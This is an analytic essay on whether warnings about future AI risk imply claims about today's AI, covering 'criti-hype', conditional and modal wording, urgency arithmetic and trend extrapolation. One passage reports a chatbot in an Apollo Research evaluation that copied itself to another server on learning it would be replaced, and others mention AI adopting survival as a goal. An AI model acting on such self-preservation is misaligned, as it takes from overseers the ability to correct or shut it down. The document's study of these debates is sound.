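# What warnings about future AI systems imply about present AI systems

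## Why do critics say that warnings about AI advertise it?

For more than ten years, researchers, campaigners and the heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned that AI systems could, within a decade, cause great harm or gain an ability that would make such harm possible. They usually give these warnings to persuade governments or the public to prepare. Critics argue that the warnings also advertise AI companies' products, because telling people that AI could soon do terrible things implies that the AI on sale now is very powerful. People who give the warnings tend to answer that they were talking about systems nobody has built yet.

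These products are mostly large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Companies train these programs on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) replied in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that if AI can end civilisation, "it can surely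 handle some work emails", so a warning can be about a real risk and still sell the product.

### Vinsel's charge and its later targets

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong*, an essay he published on Medium in 2021. He was describing critics of technology who had not noticed how much they agreed with the people they criticised. When a start-up announces that its product will transform human life, these critics accept that it will and object to the transformation. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow, in *The real AI fight*, on his blog Pluralistic, prefers another of Vinsel's phrases, "taking press releases from startups and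 covering them with hellscapes".

Vinsel's examples included Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020). Both describe technology companies as able to predict and steer what people do. The companies tell advertisers much the same thing, since that is what advertisers pay for. Vinsel objected that the critics had accepted this sales claim on trust. If targeted advertising works less well than its sellers say, the critics' warnings have made the companies look more powerful than they are.

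*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, gives an even simpler example. In 2021, US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. The paper objects that this concedes the manufacturers' main selling point, that the software can read emotions at all, and so may speed the software's spread into areas such as hiring. Merkley's worry does depend on the software being able to read emotions. Software that misreads faces could still get innocent people into trouble, but that is a different worry and much less flattering to the software.

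The claim "AI systems within a decade could do X" does not obviously depend on the present in the same way. It is no weaker if no current model can do X. Critics, including Vinsel, still began to apply the charge to AI warnings. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* reports that Vinsel called Tristan Harris, a central figure in *The Social Dilemma*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari "two of the worst thinkers on new technologies" when they wrote a newspaper article with the technologist Aza Raskin about AI's "godlike powers". The newer form of the accusation, that the companies want people to fear AI, appears in the title of a Vice podcast episode that featured Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

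Brian Merchant had made that accusation at length in March 2023, in the week of an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. In his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023), he asked why an executive would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him. He answered that fear sells AI, because users want to try the frightening thing and companies buy it for fear that their competitors will. But the column puts two very different statements side by side. Senator Chris Murphy had said that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry", a claim about an existing product that Merchant rightly dismisses. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that "at some point" it would be easy to do great harm with such models. Sutskever's claim was about the future, so Murphy's error about ChatGPT is not evidence against it.

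By October 2026 the meaning of "criti-hype" had changed. Jones (2026) defines it in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel was describing outsiders who believed the press releases, whereas Jones means the insiders who write them. One can test Vinsel's version by checking whether the product works, but testing Jones's requires evidence of what the insiders intend, which is harder to find. Seymour, who makes the charge as forcefully as anyone, does not think Coxon and Hubinger are pretending.

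### Five claims about the present

Whether a warning exaggerates today's AI depends on which claims about the present it makes or relies on. There are at least five such claims it may involve. In the table, X stands for "attack a national power grid without human help", and each row describes a world in which one claim is true and the other four are false. Unless a row specifies otherwise, utilities in that world could secure the grid within a year, and current models do no harm.

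| Claim | In the power-grid case | A world where only this claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Level claim: today's systems are very capable | Current models can do most steps of the attack | Progress has stopped, and no development of current methods will supply the missing steps |
| Rate claim: capability is growing fast | Models manage many more steps each year | They started near zero, still do little, and will level off far short of an attack |
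| Path claim: today's methods, developed further, lead to the dangerous systems | Descendants of current language models will manage the attack | Current models are weak and improve slowly, arriving only in the tenth year |
| Urgency claim: preparation must start now because it takes as long as the time that remains | Securing the grid takes ten years | Current models are weak, slow to improve and a dead end, but someone could invent a better method within the decade |
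| Present-danger claim: current systems are already dangerous | Current models already threaten the grid | An operator has put a weak model in charge of the switches, and its blunders cause blackouts; it is not getting better |

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell worries about something close to the last row. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she warns of a present danger without advertising AI. She says that people overestimate AI systems and so trust them with things they should not, and that a model with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

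Level and rate claims are the easiest to test. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare this year's models with each other and with last year's. A benchmark cannot settle a path claim, which is about what a method can become.

In his best-known argument, Doctorow attacks the path claim. He compares expecting larger language models to become superintelligent to expecting breeders of ever faster horses to end up with a locomotive. The comparison allows that the models are improving. He is less careful in describing what the other side believes. At the start of his post, he says the worriers think that language models will "someday" become advanced enough to threaten humanity. Further down, he says the "AI safety" crowd claims that its software is "on the verge of becoming self-aware". This second claim is close to a boast about the current product,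 and he attributes it even to people who said only "someday".

*Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of Doctorow's 2026 book on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite mistake by arguing that the unreliability of present models has "nothing to do with" how likely they are to improve. (The reviewer says that a language model helped to draft the relevant section.) That claim seems too strong, because a fault that survives several generations of models is some evidence about how likely later models are to improve, though far too little to justify the certainty that the reviewer criticizes in Doctorow.

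Some warnings do make claims about present systems, and critics have good grounds for objecting to those. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had learned it would be replaced and had copied itself to another server. "This has already happened," he said. Quanta's writer checked transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and found that the researchers had instructed the model to achieve its goal at all costs and had spelled out how it might copy itself. Hinton told her that his source was a paragraph in an Anthropic document, and he defended the general point that any sufficiently intelligent agent will come to want to survive. That point is about future agents, and the transcripts are mainly evidence about what this chatbot did.

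How much of this counts as hype depends on the definition. Placani, quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), defines it as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". On that definition, the clearest case is a warning that contains a false level claim. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) uses a broader definition that includes any "capability narratives" that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. A forecast about the models of 2036 could easily meet that definition because nobody can test those models yet, and so could most forecasts about any technology, including reassuring ones.

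One version of Vinsel's complaint applies fairly well to forecasts, although critics don't usually press it. Serazio calls AI "a giant market wager on life in the future". A company raising money on that basis sells investors its current models and, probably more importantly, the expectation that the next ones will be far better (a rate claim) and that its own methods will produce them (a path claim). A warner who repeats both claims without checking them has accepted what the company tells investors, which is what Vinsel accused Zuboff of doing, even if she thinks today's chatbots are rubbish. If she has checked the claims and they are true, the complaint fails, because she and the company are both right.

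### Commitment, inference and effect

Much of the quarrel persists because the two sides are answering different questions. One is what the speaker must accept to stand by both the warning and the argument for it. Another is what a listener may reasonably infer, given who is speaking and when. The third is how the warning affects people's beliefs or investment.

Suppose a seismologist says that a large earthquake could hit a city within thirty years. Her reasons imply some view of the fault under the city but nothing about tremors this week. If she said it at a press conference, people might reasonably infer that she had seen something new in her data. Sales of earthquake insurance may rise whatever she meant, and whether or not she owns the insurance company.

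*'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Coursera, as saying that claims about wiping out humanity are "an effective tactic to convince investors that maybe your technology is really powerful". Ng's point is about the effect of these claims. He may be right, but testing this would take evidence about investors, which analyzing the wording of the claims can't provide.

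Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, alleges a different effect, that talk of future catastrophe draws politicians away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, spoke of the risk of extinction from AI and praised the industry's voluntary rules in a September 2023 speech, then later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it. Even if he is right, a warning can distract people without exaggerating current AI, since an accurate warning about 2036 could do so too.

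The best-known defence of the people giving warnings, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, deals mainly with their motives. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, and reports that over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. It also shows that several company heads were worried about AI before they had companies. This is good evidence that many of the people giving warnings mean what they say, but it doesn't answer Serazio's argument that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

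The critics' most interesting point may be about what listeners infer from a warning. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) observes that most people find AI only modestly useful, while employees of the large AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. So when an insider like Coxon warns about AI, a listener might sensibly conclude that he has seen a system more capable than anything on sale, even if he said nothing about present systems. The same warning from a retired academic would give much less reason to conclude this.

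In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford warning in a glossy report that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and regretting that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison fits a company that warns about a model it already sells. If a warning says "within a decade could", the equivalent report would be about a truck that Ford plans to build in 2036. Readers could still fairly ask why Ford was going ahead with it, but they would be accusing Ford of hypocrisy, and that charge would stand whether or not the report had exaggerated anything about the trucks already on the road.

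In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI company or chatbot to promote at the time, though Seymour notes that fears like this helped to justify founding OpenAI, so the warning may still have influenced where money went. If Altman repeated it today, listeners could reasonably infer far more about OpenAI's models, and it might do far more for OpenAI's valuation. But he would literally be saying no more about current systems than he did in 2015.

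## What does a warner claim by saying "if" or "could"?

In his 2015 sentence, Altman said that developing a certain kind of machine would be dangerous, but not when anyone would manage it. A conditional warning like this has the form "if someone builds a system of kind X, harm Y is likely." A forecast warning adds a date, as when a campaigner says that systems able to do X could exist within ten years. People on both sides of the argument shift between the two, but neither kind of warning implies much about the present on its own.

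### What "if" leaves open

When an engineer tells a village "if the dam breaks, the water will reach the school in four minutes," she is describing what would happen if it broke, not claiming that it is cracked. She may have inspected it and found it sound. Her warning would be wrong only if the water would not reach the school in that time after a break, for example because a ridge would divert it.

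Philosophers disagree about much else concerning the word "if", but they agree that we can accept a conditional without its "if" part being true or close to coming true. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that we judge a conditional by adding the "if" part to our beliefs for the sake of argument and seeing whether the rest follows. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis later proposed considering the possible situations most like our own in which the "if" part is true, and checking whether the rest is true there too.

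The same point is easy to see in probabilities. Let A stand for someone building a superintelligent machine this century and H for a resulting catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is P(A) × P(H given A), and a conditional warning is about the second factor only. Suppose two researchers both put that factor at 50%. One thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone builds the machine, so her overall risk is 1%. The other thinks there is a 90% chance, so his is 45%. They can sign the same conditional warning without either of them misleading anyone. (A government deciding how much to spend would badly want to know which of them was right, and the warning would not help it.)

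A person who says "if we build superintelligence" makes one small commitment, which is to treat superintelligence as something that hasn't been ruled out. Similarly, nobody says "if the dam breaks" about a valley they know has no dam. A person who says "when" or "once" commits to much more, because "when the dam breaks" assumes that the dam will break.

### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

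The mathematician Alan Turing gave warnings of this kind in 1951, when no computer could hold a conversation. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he asked listeners to suppose for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. Once they got started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this line in a timeline of early arguments about AI risk. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning, from a BBC talk Turing gave the same year: "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". In that talk, Turing also said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He called it remote, though not astronomically remote, so his warning implied very little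 about what the computers of his day could do.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), is a more mixed case. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that if we use a machine too fast for us to interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a learning machine that directs a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

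But Wiener also made claims about how capable machines already were. Learning machines, he wrote, played "a fair amateur game at chess", and at checkers they could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. A critic in 1960 could reasonably have objected that this overstated what a loss at checkers showed. The objection would not have undermined his warning about purposes, because that warning does not depend on how well machines play games. Wiener thought speed was enough to make a machine dangerous even if it was no cleverer than the people using it. His most mundane example is a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

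In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described what would happen after someone built a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine would design a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also acknowledged how little existed, writing that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

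Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, which counts against his forecast but not against his conditional claim about what such a machine would do. It doesn't decisively refute the forecast either, since he gave only better than even odds.

In the preface to his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that AI was close to a big breakthrough. He thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century, but said he didn't know. His central sentence uses both "if" and "could": if we some day build machines that surpass human brains in general intelligence, they could become very powerful. Readers can check whether his reasoning assumes more than the preface states by using an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT),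 *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. Its premises include the claims that a superintelligence would have the means to control the earth's resources and that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. The premise closest to a forecast is that an intelligence explosion is "a serious possibility".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this history to answer the critics. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the book's website, they reply that researchers "with zero corporate incentives", themselves included, were giving the warning years before the AI companies existed. They add that whether a company profits from talk of danger has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

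This answers the charge that the warning needs an impressive product behind it, since people gave the warning for sixty years without one. It helps less in judging what a particular speaker says now, because anyone can add a false claim about this year's chatbot to Bostrom's argument, much as Hinton did in London.

Newport thinks the warnings changed. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* he writes that people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom spent years asking what would happen if a rogue AI existed. He says that after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, they began asking what will happen when we get superintelligence, though they hadn't found an argument that we will.

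He is right that the move from "if" to "when" needs an argument, but his dates are doubtful, because Good was already giving better than even odds in 1965. Yudkowsky's research organisation, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, wrote that it "doesn't know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur", which assumes that it will. In the same document, the institute suspected that AI would "require new insight", and thought that nobody yet knew how to build superintelligence. Such confidence therefore need not rest on admiration for existing software.

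### What "could" adds

Angelika Kratzer, a linguist who has written about words like "can", "could" and "must" since the 1970s, holds that the meaning of such words always depends on a set of facts supplied by the context. Saying that something could happen means that those facts do not rule it out, while saying that it must happen means that they guarantee it.

A statement that something is possible makes a different claim depending on which facts it is relative to. In Kratzer's example, a botanist in an unfamiliar country might look at the soil and climate and truthfully say that hydrangeas can grow there. If she also knows that the plant has never reached that part of the world, she can't truthfully say that hydrangeas might be growing there. The first claim is relative to the local conditions, and the second to everything she knows.

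"AI systems could do X within a decade" can be read in both ways. A speaker may mean only that nothing she knows rules it out. Or she may mean that conditions favour it, because there are enough chips, money, researchers and promising ideas for somebody to get there in ten years. The second reading does make a claim about the present, and a critic can fairly ask for evidence of it. But that claim is about the conditions for developing such systems, which can be favourable even if no present system can do even a rudimentary version of X.

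On either reading, a bare "could" is a weak claim. "AI systems could do X by 2036" is consistent with "AI systems could fail to do X by 2036". If "could" is read as a claim about what the speaker knows, it becomes easier to say truthfully the less the speaker knows, since a person with few facts can rule out very little. So it is fair to complain that many forecast warnings tell the listener hardly anything, which is different from complaining that they exaggerate.

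The table sets "could" beside some stronger and weaker wordings.

| Wording | What the speaker asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| If someone builds X, harm is likely | A link between X and the harm | X exists for years and does no harm, or an argument breaks the link |
| X could exist by 2036 | Present facts do not rule X out | A fact, available today, that does rule it out |
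| There is a 10% chance that X exists by 2036 | A degree of confidence | A poor record over many such forecasts; one outcome settles little |
| X will exist by 2036 | X is on its way | 2036 ends without X |
| This model can do X | An existing system has the ability | The model fails a fair test |

Careful writers separate the claim that advanced AI will be built from claims about what would or could follow if it were. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make three separate claims. They say that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that if human-level AI is created there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. A reader can reject the first claim and still accept the other two.

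Careless writers can easily misuse the wording in the last row. "This model could help a novice make a weapon" normally means that the model already has the ability, so it is a level claim despite the "could". "AI could help a novice make a weapon", with no date or model named, might be a level claim or a forecast. Readers can tell which only from a date or a nearby sentence.

A warning with a near date does give some reason to draw conclusions about present AI, though the reason comes from experience of how technologies develop and not from the word "could". Bostrom observes that most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and that those that will reshape the world within fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. Anyone who agrees with him and warns that AI will transform the world by 2036 should expect some early form of the relevant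 technology to exist today. This expectation is fairly modest, because a prototype can be weak and the pattern holds only for most technologies. Still, it makes a ten-year warning harder to separate from claims about present AI than a fifty-year one, and critics would do well to raise this point more often.

Some processes also give no sign of getting closer to their outcome. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it comes up 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start, and it is still twenty rolls immediately before the 1 comes up. Suppose that the missing ingredient for dangerous AI is an insight that has a one in twenty chance of turning up in any given year. The chance that it turns up within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and that chance stays the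 same however many years pass without it. A person in that world could issue a well-founded forecast warning while the best available systems were hopeless and not improving. Real AI research is probably less like rolling a die, because much of it visibly accumulates. To the extent that it does, a lack of progress is evidence that the danger is further off.

### How near does a danger have to be?

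Many critics would accept all of this and still object to warning people about a remote possibility. Warning is an act as well as a statement, and perhaps the act presupposes that the danger is near.

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle set out conditions for categorical warnings, which are those without an "if". The speaker must have reason to believe that the event will occur and that it is against the hearer's interest, and it must not already be obvious to both of them that it will occur. Searle added that most warnings are probably hypothetical, of the form "if you do not do X, Y will happen". For these, and for warnings that use "could", the natural requirement is that the speaker has reason to think the event is possible and bad for the hearer. None of these conditions limits how far in the future the event may be, so we can warn teenagers about their pensions.

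How far off a danger is matters in practice because a warning is pointless if nobody can use it. An astronomer who warned a town council that the sun will one day swell up and scorch the earth would be correct, but the council could do nothing with the warning. It would be a good warning, even billions of years ahead, if the council had to start preparing this year to be ready. So the danger has to be near enough for present action to make a difference, and how near that is depends on how long the action takes.

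Critics who ask for evidence that a danger is near usually leave out this second quantity. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recalls a 2015 remark, which it tentatively attributes to Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk from AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Newport makes a similar comparison with dinosaurs. He writes that anyone who gave an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus would face immediate demands to explain why cloning one was a realistic prospect. Newport says he will start to worry "once you convince me we're actually close to cloning dinosaurs".

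Newport makes two demands here. The more reasonable one is for some explanation of how the dangerous thing could come to exist. He complains that Yudkowsky, in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, went straight to the consequences of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would build it. By Searle's standard this demand is fair, because a person giving a warning needs reasons as well as a frightening "then" clause. Newport also demands that we be "actually close", and this second demand is the one that needs defending.

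A commenter under Newport's post, who describes himself as a superintelligence safety researcher sceptical of large language models, responded to the dinosaur comparison. He agreed with Newport that language models are not on the path to superintelligence and that it is not coming in the next five years. He then asked whether Newport believed that superintelligence is impossible, that it is almost certainly more than twenty years away, or that it might or might not come within twenty years. He argued that only the first two beliefs would justify ignoring it, and both seemed overconfident to him. He asked readers to imagine tens of thousands of experts spending billions to clone a Tyrannosaurus, with the optimists predicting success in five years and the sceptics in fifteen. In that case, he argued, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. He rejects the level claim and the path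 claim outright but still thinks the warning is sound.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gives Ng a similar answer. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he suggests that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. In his version, the move is already under way. Nobody in 2015 was trying to overpopulate Mars, but many well-funded people were trying to build machines with general intelligence. A problem that somebody is working hard to bring about deserves more thought than one that would arise only through a long series of accidents.

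Another of Russell's comparisons answers the objection that AI is too far off. As Yudkowsky reports it, if we picked up radio signals from space, saw a spaceship through our telescopes and knew that aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. This shows that thirty years is no reason to wait. It doesn't by itself answer the objection that such AI may never come, because the story takes the spaceship's existence and arrival date as given. One of the essay's readers objected along these lines that nobody runs an alarm system for alien invasions, because nobody can know that the aliens exist until someone spots a first ship.

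### The arithmetic of starting early

Some made-up numbers show how the urgency claim works. Suppose that adequate safeguards take 15 years to develop, and that dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 30 years from now. If work starts today, there is a 25% chance that the systems arrive before the safeguards are ready. Each year of delay adds five percentage points to that chance.

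| Work starts | Safeguards ready | Chance that dangerous systems arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 15 | 25% |
| In 5 years | Year 20 | 50% |
| In 10 years | Year 25 | 75% |
| In 15 years | Year 30 | 100% |

With these numbers, it is reasonable to start now, though even that is somewhat late. The calculation doesn't include the ability of today's systems, so the table would be the same however capable they were, as long as the two estimates didn't change.

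The answer changes with the numbers. If safeguards took only two years, everyone could safely do nothing until year 8. If the systems were 40 to 80 years away, a 15-year project could wait 25 years. Ng would be right on numbers like those. One of the main reasons for moving the arrival range from 10–30 years to 40–80 would be that today's systems are poor, so what they can do is evidence for or against urgency because it affects the estimated arrival date. But the urgency claim is not itself a claim about what today's systems can do.

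Waiting to prepare until there is a sign that the systems are getting close works only if the sign comes early enough. If safeguards take 15 years and the sign comes 5 years ahead, people who wait for it will be 10 years late, whether the systems arrive in year 10 or year 30. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that we should not expect an early enough sign for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work). He wrote that people who say it is too soon to prepare are implicitly proposing to wait for some unspecified future event, and that they ought to be able to produce a schedule showing what should start when. He suspected that most had never tried to draw one up.

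Yudkowsky's title comes from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of eight groups of three students, five did not react. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and that people obey it because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. This is an argument about why people hesitate, and it gives no reason to think that there is smoke.

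He also argued from history that important inventions often seem decades away, even to the experts, five years before they appear. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. When the essay came up on the discussion site MetaFilter, a commenter asked whether AI hadn't had "the exact opposite problem", having been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. Bostrom concedes that the expected date of human-level AI had receded by about a year every year since the 1940s. Together, these two patterns suggest that experts' sense of how far off an invention is can be badly wrong in either direction, which favours a wide range of possible arrival dates over a late one.

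Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite view on signs. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, describes his proposal that certain advances would act like canaries in a coal mine and give ample warning. One participant points out that the proposal depends on the warning being ample, and that if there isn't enough time between the canaries collapsing and the arrival of general AI, people should start worrying much sooner. Etzioni and Yudkowsky disagree here about how much warning there will be and how much is needed, and neither needs to claim that current systems are powerful.

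The best objection to starting early is that it may not be possible to do the work in advance. Bostrom opens his book with a fable in which a flock of sparrows sets off to find an owl chick to raise as a helper. The few who stay behind to work out how to tame owls find this extremely difficult, "especially in the absence of an actual owl to practice on". If 12 of the 15 years of safety work can begin only when something close to the dangerous system exists, starting now saves three years at most, and some of the early work will turn out to concern the wrong kind of system. Yudkowsky answers by listing research agendas that he thinks are already useful, and advises anyone who finds them worthless to spend two hours trying to think of something better. That seems right, but how much early work will prove useful is an empirical question that the warning alone can't settle. The sparrows could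 also stop looking for an owl. A warner who recommends the equivalent, halting work toward the dangerous system, doesn't have to show that safety work can begin early.

### Weak systems as an objection

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom claimed that keeping highly intelligent systems safe is hard enough to justify research now, even if those systems are decades away. Many AI researchers responded by pointing to the limits of AI at the time. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that prominent researchers found his views implausible or a distraction, "not least because A.I. systems today can barely guide robots to open doors". In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) noticed a series of opinion pieces that tried to debunk such fears by listing what AI could not do, and he thought they missed Bostrom's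 point.

Brundage was right about the logic. A robot's failure to open a door is not evidence about what a superintelligent machine would do, just as a dam's soundness is not evidence about where the water would go if it broke. The failure is relevant to when such a machine might arrive, so it would be a fair objection to someone who had predicted one by 2020, but Bostrom had not.

The Brookings essay from July 2025 has the same gap. It argues that there was "not a shred of evidence" that the AI agents of the time were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician, and that there is therefore "plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. Even if that description of the agents was fair, the conclusion depends on how long the safety work will take, which the essay doesn't estimate. The essay also calls alignment "a major unsolved problem", which gives little reason to expect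 the work to be quick.

To refute a conditional warning, a person has to argue against the link between the machine and the harm. Several people argued against Bostrom in this way. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is "no one place to improve it" and no obvious way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, suggested that AI might run into a wall of complexity that also limits human minds, leaving us with computers as smart as people and much better informed, but not superintelligent. If either is right, part of Bostrom's argument fails, regardless of how capable AI systems were in 2014. Bengio has since begun to give warnings himself, and Brookings quotes him on the danger that a generally intelligent system would adopt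 survival as a goal, but his change of mind does not show whether the wall exists.

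## What does extrapolating a trend assume about today's systems?

A person who says that AI systems could do something "within five years" needs a reason for choosing that timeframe. Since 2025 the reason has often been that AI systems are improving at a roughly steady pace on some measure and will reach a worrying level by then if the trend continues. (Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had already reasoned this way in 2023 about what models would soon be able to do in biology.) Someone can make a conditional warning without any view of present systems, but someone who extrapolates a trend is committed to some view of what today's systems can do. Some arithmetic shows how capable those systems must be for the forecast to hold.

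### Working back from the date

Suppose that a quantity doubles every d months and will reach a threshold T after t months. It doubles t/d times along the way, so its level today must be:

present level = T / 2^(t/d)

Forecasters often use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the working time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. A common threshold is a month of work, or 167 working hours. The table gives the horizon that today's best model must have for the trend to reach month-long tasks on schedule.

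| Month-long tasks arrive in | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 42 hours | 15.5 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 5 years | 5.2 hours | 26 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 10 years | 10 minutes | 4 seconds | about half a millisecond |

Somebody who expects AI systems to do month-long tasks in two years, and thinks that horizons double once a year, must believe that a current model can already do a full week's work. If she thinks they double every four months, she only has to believe that it can do two and a half hours' work. The nearer the date and the slower the assumed growth, the more capable today's systems must already be. The last entry in the table is absurd, because nobody who believed in four-month doublings would say "within a decade" when she could say "within two years", but it shows how little a forecast of "within a decade"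 can imply about today's systems.

Two people can therefore give the same date and disagree about what today's systems can do. If both say five years, one may think that current models can do most of a day's work and are improving slowly, while the other thinks they can barely pick the right file from a list but are improving very fast. A listener can't tell from the date alone which view a speaker holds, so a critic who suspects exaggeration should first ask what rate of improvement the speaker assumes.

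The forecaster can't give low estimates of both what today's models can do and how fast they are improving, though. If she says that today's models manage only three-minute tasks and that the length of task they can manage doubles once a year, month-long tasks are nearly twelve years away. To keep her forecast of "within five years", she has to raise at least one of the two estimates.

### What an error does to the date

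Rearranged, the formula gives the time to the threshold as d × log₂(T / present level). A forecaster who overstates the present level tenfold leaves out log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. The threshold then arrives 13 months later than forecast if the doubling time is 4 months, and 23 months later if it is 7. This delay is the same however far away the threshold is, so it is a serious error in a two-year forecast but a fairly small one in a ten-year forecast.

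Errors in the rate do get worse the further ahead a forecast goes, because they recur at every doubling. The next table starts from two forecasts that assume a doubling time of four months. One is for month-long tasks in two years (six doublings), and the other is for five years (fifteen doublings).

| What the forecaster got wrong | Delay to the two-year forecast | Delay to the five-year forecast |
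|---|---|---|
| The present level is a tenth of what she thought | 13 months | 13 months |
| The doubling time is really 7 months | 18 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before | 7 months | 67 months |

The last row shows a trend that slows by 10% per doubling. The slowdown would be hard to notice at first and barely affects the short forecast, but it lengthens the five-year forecast to ten and a half years. A warning about the next decade is therefore usually damaged more by a false claim about the rate of progress than by one about the current level. Critics who show that someone issuing a warning has overrated this year's chatbot have often found the less important of these two possible mistakes.

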